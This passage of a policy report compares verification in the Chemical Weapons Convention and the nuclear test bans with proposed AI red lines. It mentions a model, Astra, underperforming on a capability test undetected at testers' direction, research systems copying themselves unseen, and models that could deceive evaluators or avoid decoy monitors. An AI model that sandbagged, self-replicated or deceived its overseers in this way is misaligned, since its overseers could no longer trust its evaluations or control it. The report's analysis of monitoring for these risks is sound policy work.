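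The convention bans any chemical held for a forbidden purpose, but routine inspections cover only listed chemicals and declared sites. A government with a secret nerve agent factory would not declare it, so inspectors would not routinely visit it. Inspectors at a declared site might also miss a new agent that is not on the lists.

Novichok nerve agents show how long it can take to update the schedules. In March 2018 someone used one in Salisbury, England, against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The agent was not on any schedule at the time. The parties agreed to add two groups of Novichok agents to Schedule 1 in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. The attack was still unlawful, because Article II already covered the agent.

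To deal with secret sites, the treaty lets any state party demand a challenge inspection on the territory of another. The inspected state cannot refuse, even if it has not declared the site. It gets as little as 12 hours' notice before the team reaches its border, according to *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC*, from the Indian defence research institute IDSA. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop an inspection that it considers frivolous or abusive, but only if three-quarters of its members (31 of 41) vote to do so within 12 hours.

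After the inspection team arrives, the inspected state can take up to 108 hours to let it into the disputed area, and can cover sensitive equipment and log off computers. Inspectors at a chemical plant might still find enough evidence, because they can take samples. At an AI laboratory, however, logging off the computers would hide nearly everything the inspectors had come to see.

No state appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection. A state that requests one has to reveal at least some of its suspicions, and will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing. It may also fear that the accused state will demand an inspection in return. The right to request an inspection may still deter some cheating, but after almost 30 years without a request, a government could reasonably conclude that the risk of facing one is small.

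Routine inspections are common by comparison. Before the pandemic, the OPCW planned 241 industrial inspections a year, and it has carried out several thousand since 1997. Roughly 5,000 sites are liable to inspection, so at that rate the OPCW would inspect each one about every two decades on average, though it inspects the more dangerous sites much more often.

The treaty has succeeded most clearly with declared weapons. Eight states declared stockpiles, including the United States, Russia, India and Libya, and all of the declared chemicals have been destroyed. Russia and the United States, the two largest possessors, missed both the original 2007 deadline and the extended deadline of 2012. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. The other parties responded with extra reporting and visits instead of punishment. That was probably right, since both countries were spending heavily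 on destruction and a penalty would not have made it faster.

### Syria

In August 2013 a sarin attack on Eastern Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, killed more than 1,000 people. Syria, which was not then a party to the Convention, joined under American and Russian pressure and agreed to surrender its arsenal, which averted Western military strikes, according to The National's *Syria regains voting rights at UN chemical weapons watchdog* (2026).

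Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Ships removed the last of them in June 2014, during a civil war, and other countries finished destroying them in early 2016. But the declaration was false. It covered 26 sites, and the OPCW believes the government left out roughly 100 more, according to i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*.

Chemical attacks continued. The OPCW sent a fact-finding mission in 2014, but it could only establish whether someone had used chemical weapons, not who. A joint investigation with the UN could name those responsible. In October 2017 it blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun, and Russia vetoed the renewal of the investigation's mandate in the Security Council.

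In June 2018 the states parties got around the veto by voting 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify the perpetrators itself. The Convention allows decisions by a two-thirds majority of those voting if consensus fails, so Russia could not veto the proposal. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have no comparable way to decide who is responsible for an attack.

In April 2020, the new investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks on Ltamenah, a village in western Syria, in March 2017. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons involved and the places where it had made and kept them, but Syria did not comply.

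In April 2021 the parties voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend some of Syria's rights, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. China, Iran, Russia and Syria were among those voting against. Syria, the first member to receive this penalty, could no longer vote in the OPCW or stand for election to its Council, but all its obligations remained.

The punishment was mild for gassing civilians, and it came four years after the attacks. The Convention also lets the parties recommend collective measures, such as sanctions, and refer the gravest cases to the Security Council, where Russia could protect Syria, as it had in 2017. In terms of the deterrence condition, the OPCW had raised *p*, the chance of a confirmed finding, but *C*, the cost to the cheater, stayed low. Western governments had imposed some punishment outside the treaty. The United States bombed a Syrian airbase in 2017, then attacked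 several sites with France and the United Kingdom in April 2018.

*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the three governments should have demanded a challenge inspection instead of attacking in 2018. This would have tested the treaty's strongest tool and avoided an argument over whether the strikes were legal. But it would probably not have settled much, because Syria could have used the permitted delay to move evidence, and even a clear finding would have gone back to governments that already disagreed about what to do.

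The hidden programme came to light only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new authorities let the inspectors in, and in May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of chemical bombs and rockets. The OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), a decision by the parties, had already authorised the Council to restore Syria's rights and stated that this set no precedent. The Council restored them by consensus on 9 July 2026 and approved plans to destroy part of the newly discovered stock.

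Enforcement against Syria removed a large declared arsenal and produced a public finding of guilt, but it failed to stop the attacks or obtain an honest declaration. Removing the 1,300 tonnes may well have prevented worse attacks, but it depended on a threat of force that the treaty does not provide.

### The OPCW and artificial intelligence

The OPCW began to give AI more attention in 2024. In April it met AI experts, including some from IBM and Google DeepMind according to the campaign group AiXist (2025). In October it held a conference in Morocco, and it then appointed a working group of 15 specialists. The group's findings appear in the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March.

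The working group's main concern is that AI may reduce the need for expertise. In the past, someone who wanted to make a nerve agent needed practical experience as well as ingredients and equipment. AI software can now help to plan how to make a chemical, and some suppliers do not check who their users are. The report cites an experiment in which researchers altered a commercial drug-discovery model, which then generated tens of thousands of molecules with very high predicted toxicity. Someone would still have to make the substances and find out whether they worked, but the experiment shows that a fixed list of chemicals might be poorly suited to software that proposes new ones.

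Cloud laboratories could also weaken the present system. Their customers send instructions over the internet, and robots run the experiments at the company's premises. Authorities often look for suspicious purchases of chemicals and equipment, but these customers need not buy either. The working group therefore expects more of the evidence to be digital, such as unusual queries on chemistry platforms or anonymous access for sensitive work. It recommends that the OPCW list these warning signs for national authorities and keep a register of companies that sell AI tools for planning chemical synthesis.

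It also discusses steps those companies might take, including checking users' identities, blocking requests for prohibited chemicals and testing models for dangerous abilities before release. None of these steps would be compulsory. The report acknowledges that the OPCW "does not have a mandate to provide governance for the misuse of AI".

Much of the report concerns how the OPCW itself could use AI. The first project would be a system that translates declarations, extracts their data and makes it searchable, with experts approving each record. Software could then look for inconsistencies, for example by comparing the ink ingredient company's reported exports with the imports reported by other countries. An inspector would still have to find out whether a mismatch was a typing error.

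The 16 recommendations do not include declaring AI tools or adding them to a schedule, and no state appears to have formally proposed either step. Both would be legally difficult. The schedules are lists of chemicals, and the parties can add a chemical through a simplified procedure, as they did with the Novichok agents. Adding software would probably require a full amendment, which any state party can defeat by voting against it.

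The Convention already covers some misuse of AI. Under Article I, a state party must never help "anyone", "in any way", to do what the Convention prohibits, so a government that knowingly used an AI system to help terrorists make a nerve agent would be in breach. This clause is broader than the assistance clause in the Biological Weapons Convention but, like it, does not cover a company that carelessly releases a model that could give the same help.

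### Could a model go on a schedule?

The Convention's most useful idea for AI is probably its separation of the ban from the lists. A treaty could prohibit all deliberate use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and then list the kinds of model that need declarations and tests. Using an unlisted model for a forbidden purpose would still be illegal, and inspectors would not have to examine every chatbot.

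Deciding which models belong on which schedule is harder. A model trained only to design nerve agents would have almost no peaceful use, so it would fit Schedule 1. Specialised chemistry software might go on Schedule 2. General-purpose frontier models have millions of customers and so most resemble the bulk chemicals on Schedule 3, which the convention regulates most lightly. But a frontier model might help a weapon maker more than the specialised software would, so wide commercial use is a poor reason for inspecting AI models less.

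A declared site could be the company that trains a model and the data centres it uses. Training compute could serve as the threshold quantity, because inspectors can count the chips and estimate how long they ran. Advance declarations would also work well, since developers usually plan large training runs months ahead. But the deadlines would have to be much shorter. The OPCW has a year to make its first visit to a new plant, whereas OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first warning that the model might have critical cyber capabilities.

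The most serious flaw in the analogy between chemicals and AI models is that models can be copied. Inspectors can look for a missing tonne of a chemical because it cannot be in two places at once. If an employee copies a model onto a drive and takes the drive home, the company still has the original, so inspectors would find nothing missing. If a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, the list of declared sites would have to include every computer able to run it.

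Chips are more like chemicals than AI models are, because a chip can't be copied as easily as a file. Inspectors could account for a large stock of chips, and a state would need many to train a frontier model or run thousands of copies at once. Tracking chips would not help against one criminal with a stolen model and a few powerful machines.

AI models are also harder to test than chemicals. Chemists need to establish a substance's toxicity only once, and a laboratory can then identify the substance from a small sample. Nobody knows exactly what a new model can do until someone tests it, and its abilities may grow when a user trains it further or connects it to better tools. A model that tested below a threshold might therefore exceed it months later, even if the developer has changed nothing. Unlike a sample of sarin, a model can also underperform on a test when instructed to, as Astra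 did, undetected, at the direction of OpenAI's testers.

The OPCW's rules for laboratories suggest a partial remedy. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains that the outside laboratories that analyse OPCW samples must take part in proficiency tests to keep their status. An AI inspectorate could similarly test evaluators by secretly training a dangerous ability into a model, then revoke the licences of those that fail to find it. This would measure the evaluators' skill, but they could still miss an ability that nobody had thought to look for.

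| | Chemical Weapons Convention | A similar system for AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | 193 states parties, and companies through national law | States parties, and developers through national law |
| What exactly does it ban? | Any toxic chemical held for a forbidden purpose, whether or not it is on a schedule | Any use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction, whether or not the model is on a list |
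| How would anyone see a breach? | Declarations, routine inspections above set quantities, investigations of attacks and, in theory, challenge inspections | Declarations of training runs, capability evaluations and inspections of data centres, with no reliable way to find stolen or downloaded copies |
| Who decides that there was one? | OPCW investigators report, and the states parties can act on their findings by a two-thirds vote | A similar body, if the leading AI states accepted one in which they had no veto |
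| What follows? | A demand to put things right, loss of voting rights, recommended sanctions or referral to the Security Council | Perhaps loss of access to chips or markets, which would cost more than a vote |

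## The nuclear test bans: prohibiting an event that instruments can detect

Instruments on other continents can detect a large nuclear explosion even if the government responsible wants to keep it secret, whereas chemical inspectors usually have to visit a factory to find out what it makes. Three treaties depend on this ability to detect explosions from a distance. A 1963 treaty banned tests everywhere except underground, a 1974 treaty limited the size of American and Soviet underground tests, and a 1996 treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions but has never entered into force.

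Scientists contributed to the nuclear test ban treaties from the start. In 1958 they worked out what instruments could detect, before diplomats had agreed on what to ban.

### Geneva, 1958

By the mid-1950s, fallout from atmospheric tests had alarmed the public, and both superpowers were willing to discuss a ban. The Soviet Union wanted states to stop testing before they arranged controls, while the United States wanted the controls first. In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed that technical experts study whether anyone could police a ban, and the Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August.

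Governments chose the participants, but they did not choose the scientists who met in Beijing in 2024. The American delegates were three physicists, with a few junior diplomats observing. The Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat, as Richards and Zavales recount in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (1996). The Soviets spent the first two days trying to get the West to agree that a successful conference would mean an end to testing, according to Herbert Scoville of the CIA in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*. The Western scientists insisted on discussing only technical questions, and the Soviets eventually gave way.

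The experts agreed on four kinds of evidence: sound waves, radioactive debris, radio signals and seismic waves. Together these would reveal most tests in the air or the oceans. When a test is deep underground, the debris stays trapped and only seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce, reach distant instruments.

The experts had one accepted way to tell an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, and at some stations the ground first moves down. A station must record that first movement clearly above the background noise, and the experts wanted at least five stations to do so.

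The number of monitoring stations the world would need depended on how small an explosion they had to identify. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of one-kiloton events would take about 650 stations. (A kiloton is the explosive power of 1,000 tonnes of TNT.) The Soviets had proposed 100 to 110. Sir William Penney, who led the British scientists, suggested aiming for five kilotons, which would need 160 to 170 stations on land and about ten ships. Both sides accepted a system based on his plan.

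The experts had very little data because only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion had ever taken place, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test in Nevada the year before. The Soviets relied more on theory. Scoville recalls that a Soviet Nobel laureate amused his Western colleagues by saying the experimental evidence must be wrong because it conflicted with his theories.

They also left open the important question of when an event would lead to an inspection. Even the agreed network would leave 20 to 100 events of five kilotons or more unidentified each year. The West wanted every suspicious event inspected, while the Soviets wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member.

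### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

Formal negotiations began ten weeks later, but the technical agreement soon broke down. In January 1959 the Americans presented data from a new series of underground tests, which suggested that the agreed network would reliably identify explosions only above about 20 kilotons. James Fisk, who had led the American experts, thought the new data considerably more reliable than the Rainier data, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look just like five-kiloton explosions.

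A second American finding was worse for supporters of a ban. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that a tester could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. He thought this could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300, though a government panel put the likely reduction in apparent yield at a factor of about ten. The Soviets asked why a country that sincerely wanted a treaty would spend money studying how to evade it.

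Inspections might have settled the doubtful cases, but the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many to allow. In 1960 the United States wanted about 20 a year on Soviet territory. By early 1963 it would have accepted seven, but the Soviets offered three. The treaty they signed that August avoided the problem by banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each state could monitor with its own aircraft, satellites and instruments. It also banned any underground test that spread radioactive debris beyond the tester's borders. Some later tests leaked debris across borders, and the usual response was a diplomatic protest.

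The treaty reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race. Richards and Zavales count more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades, about one a week. They find that much of the pessimism of 1959 was mistaken. By the late 1960s, monitoring had already reached the standard the United States wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built the Geneva network. By the early 1970s, the number of Soviet and Chinese earthquakes that seismologists could confuse with a five-kiloton explosion was roughly zero.

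Better seismology alone might not have produced a full ban in 1963. Some of the people who stressed the uncertainties, such as the physicist Edward Teller, opposed a ban anyway. Even with scientists' estimates of how many tests a network would miss, governments had to decide how many missed tests they could tolerate. An AI evaluator asked whether a test for dangerous abilities is "good enough" has the same problem.

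### 150 kilotons, and a mistake about rock

In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of July 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep their underground tests below 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. To check compliance, each side had to estimate the size of the other's explosions from seismic waves.

Seismologists measure the strength of those waves as a magnitude, *m*. Richards and Zavales cite a published relation for the Nevada test site, where *Y* is the yield in kilotons and the logarithm is to base 10:

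*m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*

For the Balapan area of the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, a later study found:

*m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*

The logarithm of 1 is 0 and the logarithm of 150 is about 2.18, which gives these magnitudes:

| Yield | Nevada | Balapan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 3.92 | 4.45 |
| 150 kilotons | 5.68 | 6.08 |

A bomb of a given yield produces a stronger seismic signal in Kazakhstan than in Nevada. The rock in Kazakhstan is old, cold and hard, and carries seismic waves well. The upper mantle beneath Nevada is hotter and absorbs more of their energy.

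Suppose the Soviets exploded exactly 150 kilotons at Balapan. An analyst would measure a magnitude of 6.08. If she used the Nevada formula, she would subtract 3.92, divide by 0.81 and get a logarithm of about 2.67. That corresponds to a yield of roughly 465 kilotons, so a lawful test would appear to be about three times the legal limit.

For years, many American analysts made too small an allowance for geology. In the mid-1980s the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the limit. The treaty was then stuck in the Senate, "mired in arguments over Soviet cheating", according to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the seismic evidence was consistent with Soviet compliance.

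The treaty's protocol partly addressed this problem by requiring each side to give the other geological data and the yields of some past tests, so that analysts could calibrate their formulas. But the two sides were to exchange the data only on ratification, which the accusations helped delay. In 1988 the two governments let each other's scientists measure an explosion at each test site with cables buried near the bomb. The treaty entered into force in 1990 after what a UN paper calls intensive negotiations on verification.

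The treaty limited yield, but seismologists could measure only magnitude, and the magnitude produced by a given yield depended on where the explosion took place. In 1960, negotiators had considered setting the limit at magnitude 4.75 instead. That would have made breaches easier to establish, but it would have allowed explosions of about 10 kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 in Kazakhstan. AI rules involve a similar choice between limiting training compute and limiting a model's abilities. Compute is easier to measure, but two models trained with the same amount can differ greatly in what they can do.

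### How small is zero?

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has no yield limit to measure. Article I, reproduced in *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), prohibits each party from carrying out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". Each party must also prevent such explosions anywhere under its control and must not encourage or take part in them elsewhere.

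The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. As Goldblat (1997) explains, this left room for a dispute over hydronuclear experiments, which release only a small amount of nuclear energy. The nuclear powers initially disagreed about how small an explosion should be exempt. The United States wanted a side agreement among the five recognised nuclear powers allowing tests equivalent to up to four pounds of TNT. China wanted to ban any weapon test that released nuclear energy, partly because it feared it lacked the technology for such small tests, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group.

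In 1995 the Pentagon argued for tests of up to 500 tons, but other American agencies opposed this. On 10 August France gave up its own demand for a threshold, and the next day President Clinton committed the United States to "a true zero yield ban", as the Acronym Institute records. In October Clinton announced that Russia had also agreed to seek a zero-yield treaty, according to FAS's *The Status of Negotiations*.

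The treaty does not contain the words "zero yield". The zero-yield reading is based on these statements and the rest of the negotiating record, which the Vienna Convention lets interpreters consult when a text is ambiguous. Daryl Kimball writes in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that all five recognised nuclear powers now understand the ban to cover any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction.

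The "zero" standard still allows a good deal of weapons work. Evans notes in *Remedying the Limitations of the CTBT?* that the treaty does not cover computer simulations of tests or subcritical experiments, in which scientists use conventional explosives to compress nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The treaty also does not ban tiny fusion reactions set off by lasers, or preparations for a test, according to FAS's *Article I*, a copy of the US government's analysis of the text.

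Defining "nuclear explosion" might have prevented later arguments, but it would have forced governments to discuss bomb physics in detail and might have encouraged them to design experiments just outside the definition. The nuclear powers did at least state publicly what they meant by this vague term, which no government has done for "unduly" in the Beijing list.

### Listening for an explosion

The treaty established a worldwide network, the International Monitoring System. When complete it will have 337 facilities, and 307 were certified and working in February 2026, according to a statement by the head of the test-ban organisation (CTBTO), Robert Floyd (Floyd (2026)). It uses four technologies:

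- seismic stations, 170 in all, which detect waves in the ground;
- hydroacoustic stations, which listen in the oceans;
- infrasound stations, which pick up very low sounds in the air;
- radionuclide stations, which sample the air for radioactive particles and gases.

The number of seismic stations is almost the same as the number of land posts that the experts recommended in 1958. Fifty send data continuously to a centre in Vienna, and the rest supply it on request. Seismic stations first detect and locate an event. Any radioactive gases that escape can then show that it was nuclear. A station in Japan detected radioactive xenon almost eight weeks after North Korea's 2013 test.

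The network's designers aimed to detect explosions of 1,000 tonnes anywhere in the world. Floyd told the Russian newspaper Kommersant in November 2026 that the threshold is now about 500 tonnes. The network detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017. It has also helped to answer false accusations. Rudaw reports that Floyd rejected social media claims that two seismic events in Iran in late 2024 were secret nuclear tests.

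Much of the evidence comes from monitoring facilities in rival states. Russia hosts 32 of these facilities, and certified the last in December 2023, weeks after withdrawing its ratification of the treaty. All 188 signatories can see the data, so a small country with no spy satellites can check an American or Chinese claim about a nuclear test.

But the network cannot detect every explosion the treaty forbids. Floyd told Kommersant that its sensitivity will improve but will never be enough to detect explosions close to zero. Muffling a test in a cavity may also still work. If the cavity reduced the apparent yield tenfold, a four-kiloton test would look like one of 400 tonnes and could escape notice. Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar* reports that in 2026 American scientists set off conventional explosives in a large chamber about 300 metres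 under Nevada to learn how to recognise such tests. The United States suspects China of conducting this kind of test in secret (Trevithick 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*).

### Inspectors who cannot yet inspect

On-site inspections are meant to settle the doubtful cases. Once the treaty is in force, any party could request one, and inspectors could search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres. They would look for much the same evidence the 1958 experts listed, such as recent tunnels, signs of excavation and radioactive material, and might drill for a sample.

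At least 30 of the 51 members of the organisation's Executive Council would have to approve the inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's own council vote to stop it. A suspected nuclear tester would therefore have a much better chance of keeping inspectors out, since it would need only 22 members to vote no or abstain.

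In November, about 250 experts practised inspecting a suspected nuclear test site in the Namibian desert, where the organisers had planted evidence of an imaginary test. Some played the inspectors, while others played the accused state or the states that had asked for the inspection. It was the third such exercise, after ones in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014, according to Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). No real inspection has taken place, because the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not in force.

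The treaty can enter into force only when 44 named states, which had nuclear weapons or the potential to make them, have all ratified it. Kommersant counts 35 ratifications among them. The United States, China, Egypt, Israel and Iran have signed but not ratified. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the American position.

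Negotiators had good reason to insist on these states, because a test ban without the nuclear powers would have little purpose. But the rule gave each of the 44 a veto over the whole treaty. Supporters had already got around one veto when the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that negotiated the treaty by consensus, failed to agree in August 1996. They took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote on 10 September (IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026)). They could not get around the 44 vetoes in the same way, because an Assembly vote could not make any state ratify the treaty.

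Under the Vienna Convention, the signatories still have a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, and a nuclear test would presumably breach it. However, the duty ends once a state makes clear it does not intend to become a party. The first Trump administration said it would not seek ratification, so lawyers could dispute whether the United States still has this duty.

Governments have largely behaved as if the ban were in force. They carried out more than 2,000 tests before the treaty opened for signature, and fewer than a dozen since. The treaty probably contributed to the decline, though the end of the Cold War and better computer simulations also reduced the demand for tests.

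### The accusations of 2026

The gap between zero and 500 tonnes has become a serious political problem. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not observing the zero-yield standard. On 29 October 2025 President Trump ordered the "Department of War" to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries.

President Trump's order to test nuclear weapons was unclear. Lewis and Stein point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (2025) that the Department of Energy conducts nuclear tests, and that some people took the order to be about missiles. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

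In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's arms control chief, accused China of conducting nuclear explosive tests and preparing for tests with yields "in the hundreds of tons" (NTD's *US Releases New Details on Alleged 2020 Chinese Nuclear Test*). American officials pointed to an event on 22 June 2020 near Lop Nur, China's old test site. ThePrint reported that China denied the charge.

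Floyd first replied on 6 February, saying that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion at that time (Floyd (2026), in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*). In a second reply on 17 February, he said it had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), an analysis by the Japanese institute JIIA, compares the two statements. They are compatible because both events were far below 500 tonnes, and Floyd said that the data alone could not establish their cause.

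Christopher Yeaw, a State Department official, was much more confident. According to RBC-Ukraine, he said there was very little chance that the signal was anything but a single explosion, and that it resembled neither a mining blast nor an earthquake. Two events are hard to reconcile with one explosion, and the coordinates Floyd gave for them are nearly 60 kilometres apart, although location estimates for such weak signals can be very inaccurate. The United States may have secret evidence, but other governments cannot assess it.

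The CTBTO had also overstated what its network could detect. The day after Trump's order, Floyd said that the network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet" (Floyd 2025, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*). Less than four months later he had to explain that it could not do this below about 500 tonnes. An AI inspectorate would be wise to publish its detection limits before someone makes an accusation.

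The United States has not carried out a nuclear explosive test since 1992 and has not said clearly whether it will. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned in August that any new test could lead to others (Lederer 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). In September, Russia's foreign ministry said Russia would respond in kind if the United States or another signatory tested, according to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk.

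Governments may be able to close the gap without waiting for the treaty. Kimball wants the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary measures at their old test sites. American and Chinese officials have discussed visits to each other's nuclear laboratories, and a source told CNN that the United States would be open to discussing visits to test sites too (Scripps News' *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*). The talks were informal and preliminary, but both governments could learn more from a few seismometers and visitors at Lop Nur and in Nevada than from trading more accusations.

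### Which AI red lines produce a signal?

A nuclear test produces seismic waves that foreign stations can record, and the tester cannot stop the waves or erase those records. Most AI red lines, by contrast, concern a model's abilities or what it does inside a computer. When the Fudan researchers' systems copied themselves, nobody outside the laboratory could have known.

The line on cyberattacks comes closest of the Beijing red lines to prohibiting a detectable event. An attack reaches someone else's machines, and the victim may notice it, as Hugging Face did in July. It is harder to identify the attacker and then establish how much a person directed the attack. Human criminals break into computers every day, so investigators have to distinguish an autonomous attack from ordinary ones, much as seismologists distinguish explosions from earthquakes. Investigators have the added difficulty that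 an attacker can deliberately imitate ordinary criminal activity.

An AI model's self-replication is detectable if the copy leaves its developer's premises, because an alert network operator might notice the transfer of such a large file. Governments could also set up deliberately vulnerable decoy computers in many countries and share what they detected. This would be the closest equivalent to a seismic network for AI agents, but a careful agent might avoid the decoys, and a model that copied itself within its developer's own data centre would not encounter them.

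Deception and weapons assistance are much harder to detect than a nuclear test. If a model deceives its evaluators well, their test results will look reassuring. Advice on a pathogen may look like an ordinary conversation, and the first sign of it outside the computer could be an outbreak.

The test bans suggest another approach, prohibiting a visible step that the hidden danger depends on. They leave existing weapons alone but make it harder to develop new designs with confidence. For AI, the visible step might be a very large training run, which uses a great deal of electricity and many chips, and some draft treaties propose monitoring data centres for this reason. The 1963 treaty shows the limits of this approach, since the superpowers moved their tests underground.

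A nuclear test too small to detect is generally less useful for developing a new bomb, so the most serious violations tend to be the easiest to detect. This may not hold for AI, because a stolen frontier model keeps its abilities when it runs on a few hidden machines.

| | 1963 treaty | 1974 treaty | 1996 treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | 126 states parties | The United States and Russia | Nobody fully until it enters into force; signatories must not defeat its purpose |
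| What exactly does it ban? | Tests in the air, in space and under water, and underground tests that spread debris abroad | Underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons | Any nuclear explosion, which the nuclear powers read as zero yield |
| How would anyone see a breach? | Each state's own satellites, aircraft and instruments | Seismic estimates, and measurements at the test site under the 1990 rules | A shared network above about 500 tonnes; inspections only after entry into force |
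| Who decides that there was one? | Each party for itself | Each party, after consultations | States, using data from the CTBTO, which does not give a verdict |
| What follows? | Protest, or withdrawal by other parties | Protest, or withdrawal by the other party | For now, protest and perhaps retaliatory tests; once in force, loss of rights, collective measures or referral to the UN |

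## Autonomous weapons: a proposed AI prohibition inside a treaty forum

The AI red line that governments have discussed longest is a ban on "killer robots", weapons that select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. It is one of the Global Call's ten examples, but diplomats had been discussing it for eleven years when the call appeared. Their talks take place within an existing treaty to which new bans can be added, and no other proposed red line has such a treaty.

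That treaty is the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). It contains few rules itself, and the prohibitions are in separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Each state chooses which protocols to accept. The 128 parties decide by consensus, as in the biological weapons talks, so each has a veto. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the countries that have most notably used this rule to stop talks on a binding treaty about autonomous weapons.

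### Blinding lasers

The CCW has banned a weapon before armies widely used it. In the early 1990s a Chinese company was marketing a portable laser that could damage eyesight, and the US Army was developing anti-sensor lasers that could also blind people. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had been holding expert meetings on the subject since 1989. In September 1995 the Pentagon gave up lasers designed to blind, and the following month the CCW's parties adopted a protocol banning them.

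The protocol forbids states from using or transferring laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind the naked eye permanently, even if the weapons have other functions. It defines permanent blindness as eyesight worse than 20/200 with both eyes and no prospect of recovery. Because a breach depends on what the designer intended, a tank's range-finder that happens to blind a soldier is lawful, although its users must take feasible precautions. A laser that its maker describes as a weapon against cameras might also be lawful, even if it is strong enough to blind.

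The protocol on blinding lasers has no inspectors. Inspecting a depot would reveal little, because armies own thousands of lasers for aiming and measuring, and the protocol does not forbid them to make or keep blinding ones. Evidence of a breach would come from doctors examining victims' burned retinas.

No army is known to have adopted blinding lasers widely since the protocol banned them. The protocol probably helped, though ordinary weapons already served the same purpose. Autonomy is much more useful to armies. For example, it can let a drone finish its attack after the enemy jams its radio link. Armies would therefore give up more under a ban on autonomous weapons than they did under the laser protocol.

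It may also be too late to ban autonomous weapons before they are used. In August 2026 experts knew of no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting people, according to Al-Monitor (2026), but the ICRC said armies already used autonomous weapons on the battlefield. The UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president warned that month that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line".

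### What counts as human control

Government experts began discussing autonomous weapons under the CCW in 2014 and agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019. In 2023 the parties told them to formulate elements of an "instrument" without deciding whether it would be binding. The experts spent 30 days in formal meetings on this between 2024 and 2026.

Most governments came to favour a two-part approach. A treaty would ban autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully or control adequately, and regulate all the others. A missile defence system on a warship, which has to react faster than its crew can, would therefore be regulated rather than banned.

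Campaigners wanted the dividing line to be "meaningful human control". The phrase is popular because almost everyone can agree with it, but it does not specify how much control is enough. For example, one officer might have three seconds to approve each target a computer suggests, while another sends a drone to attack any warship it finds in a small, otherwise empty patch of sea during the next 20 minutes. The first officer approves every strike, but the second may have a much better idea of what the weapon will hit.

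The United States has preferred its own policy's phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", which leaves more to commanders. By December 2025 the experts had provisionally settled on "context-appropriate human judgement and control", according to GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the expert group. This sounds even vaguer, but the draft went on to list things that a state could check in its own forces:

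- limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks;
- no significant change to the mission by the system itself without a human;
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism that makes it destroy or disable itself.

The draft also banned the use of any autonomous weapon whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. Several of its other prohibitions added little to existing law. For example, it forbade using autonomous weapons to attack civilians, which is already illegal with any weapon.

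### The text of September 2026

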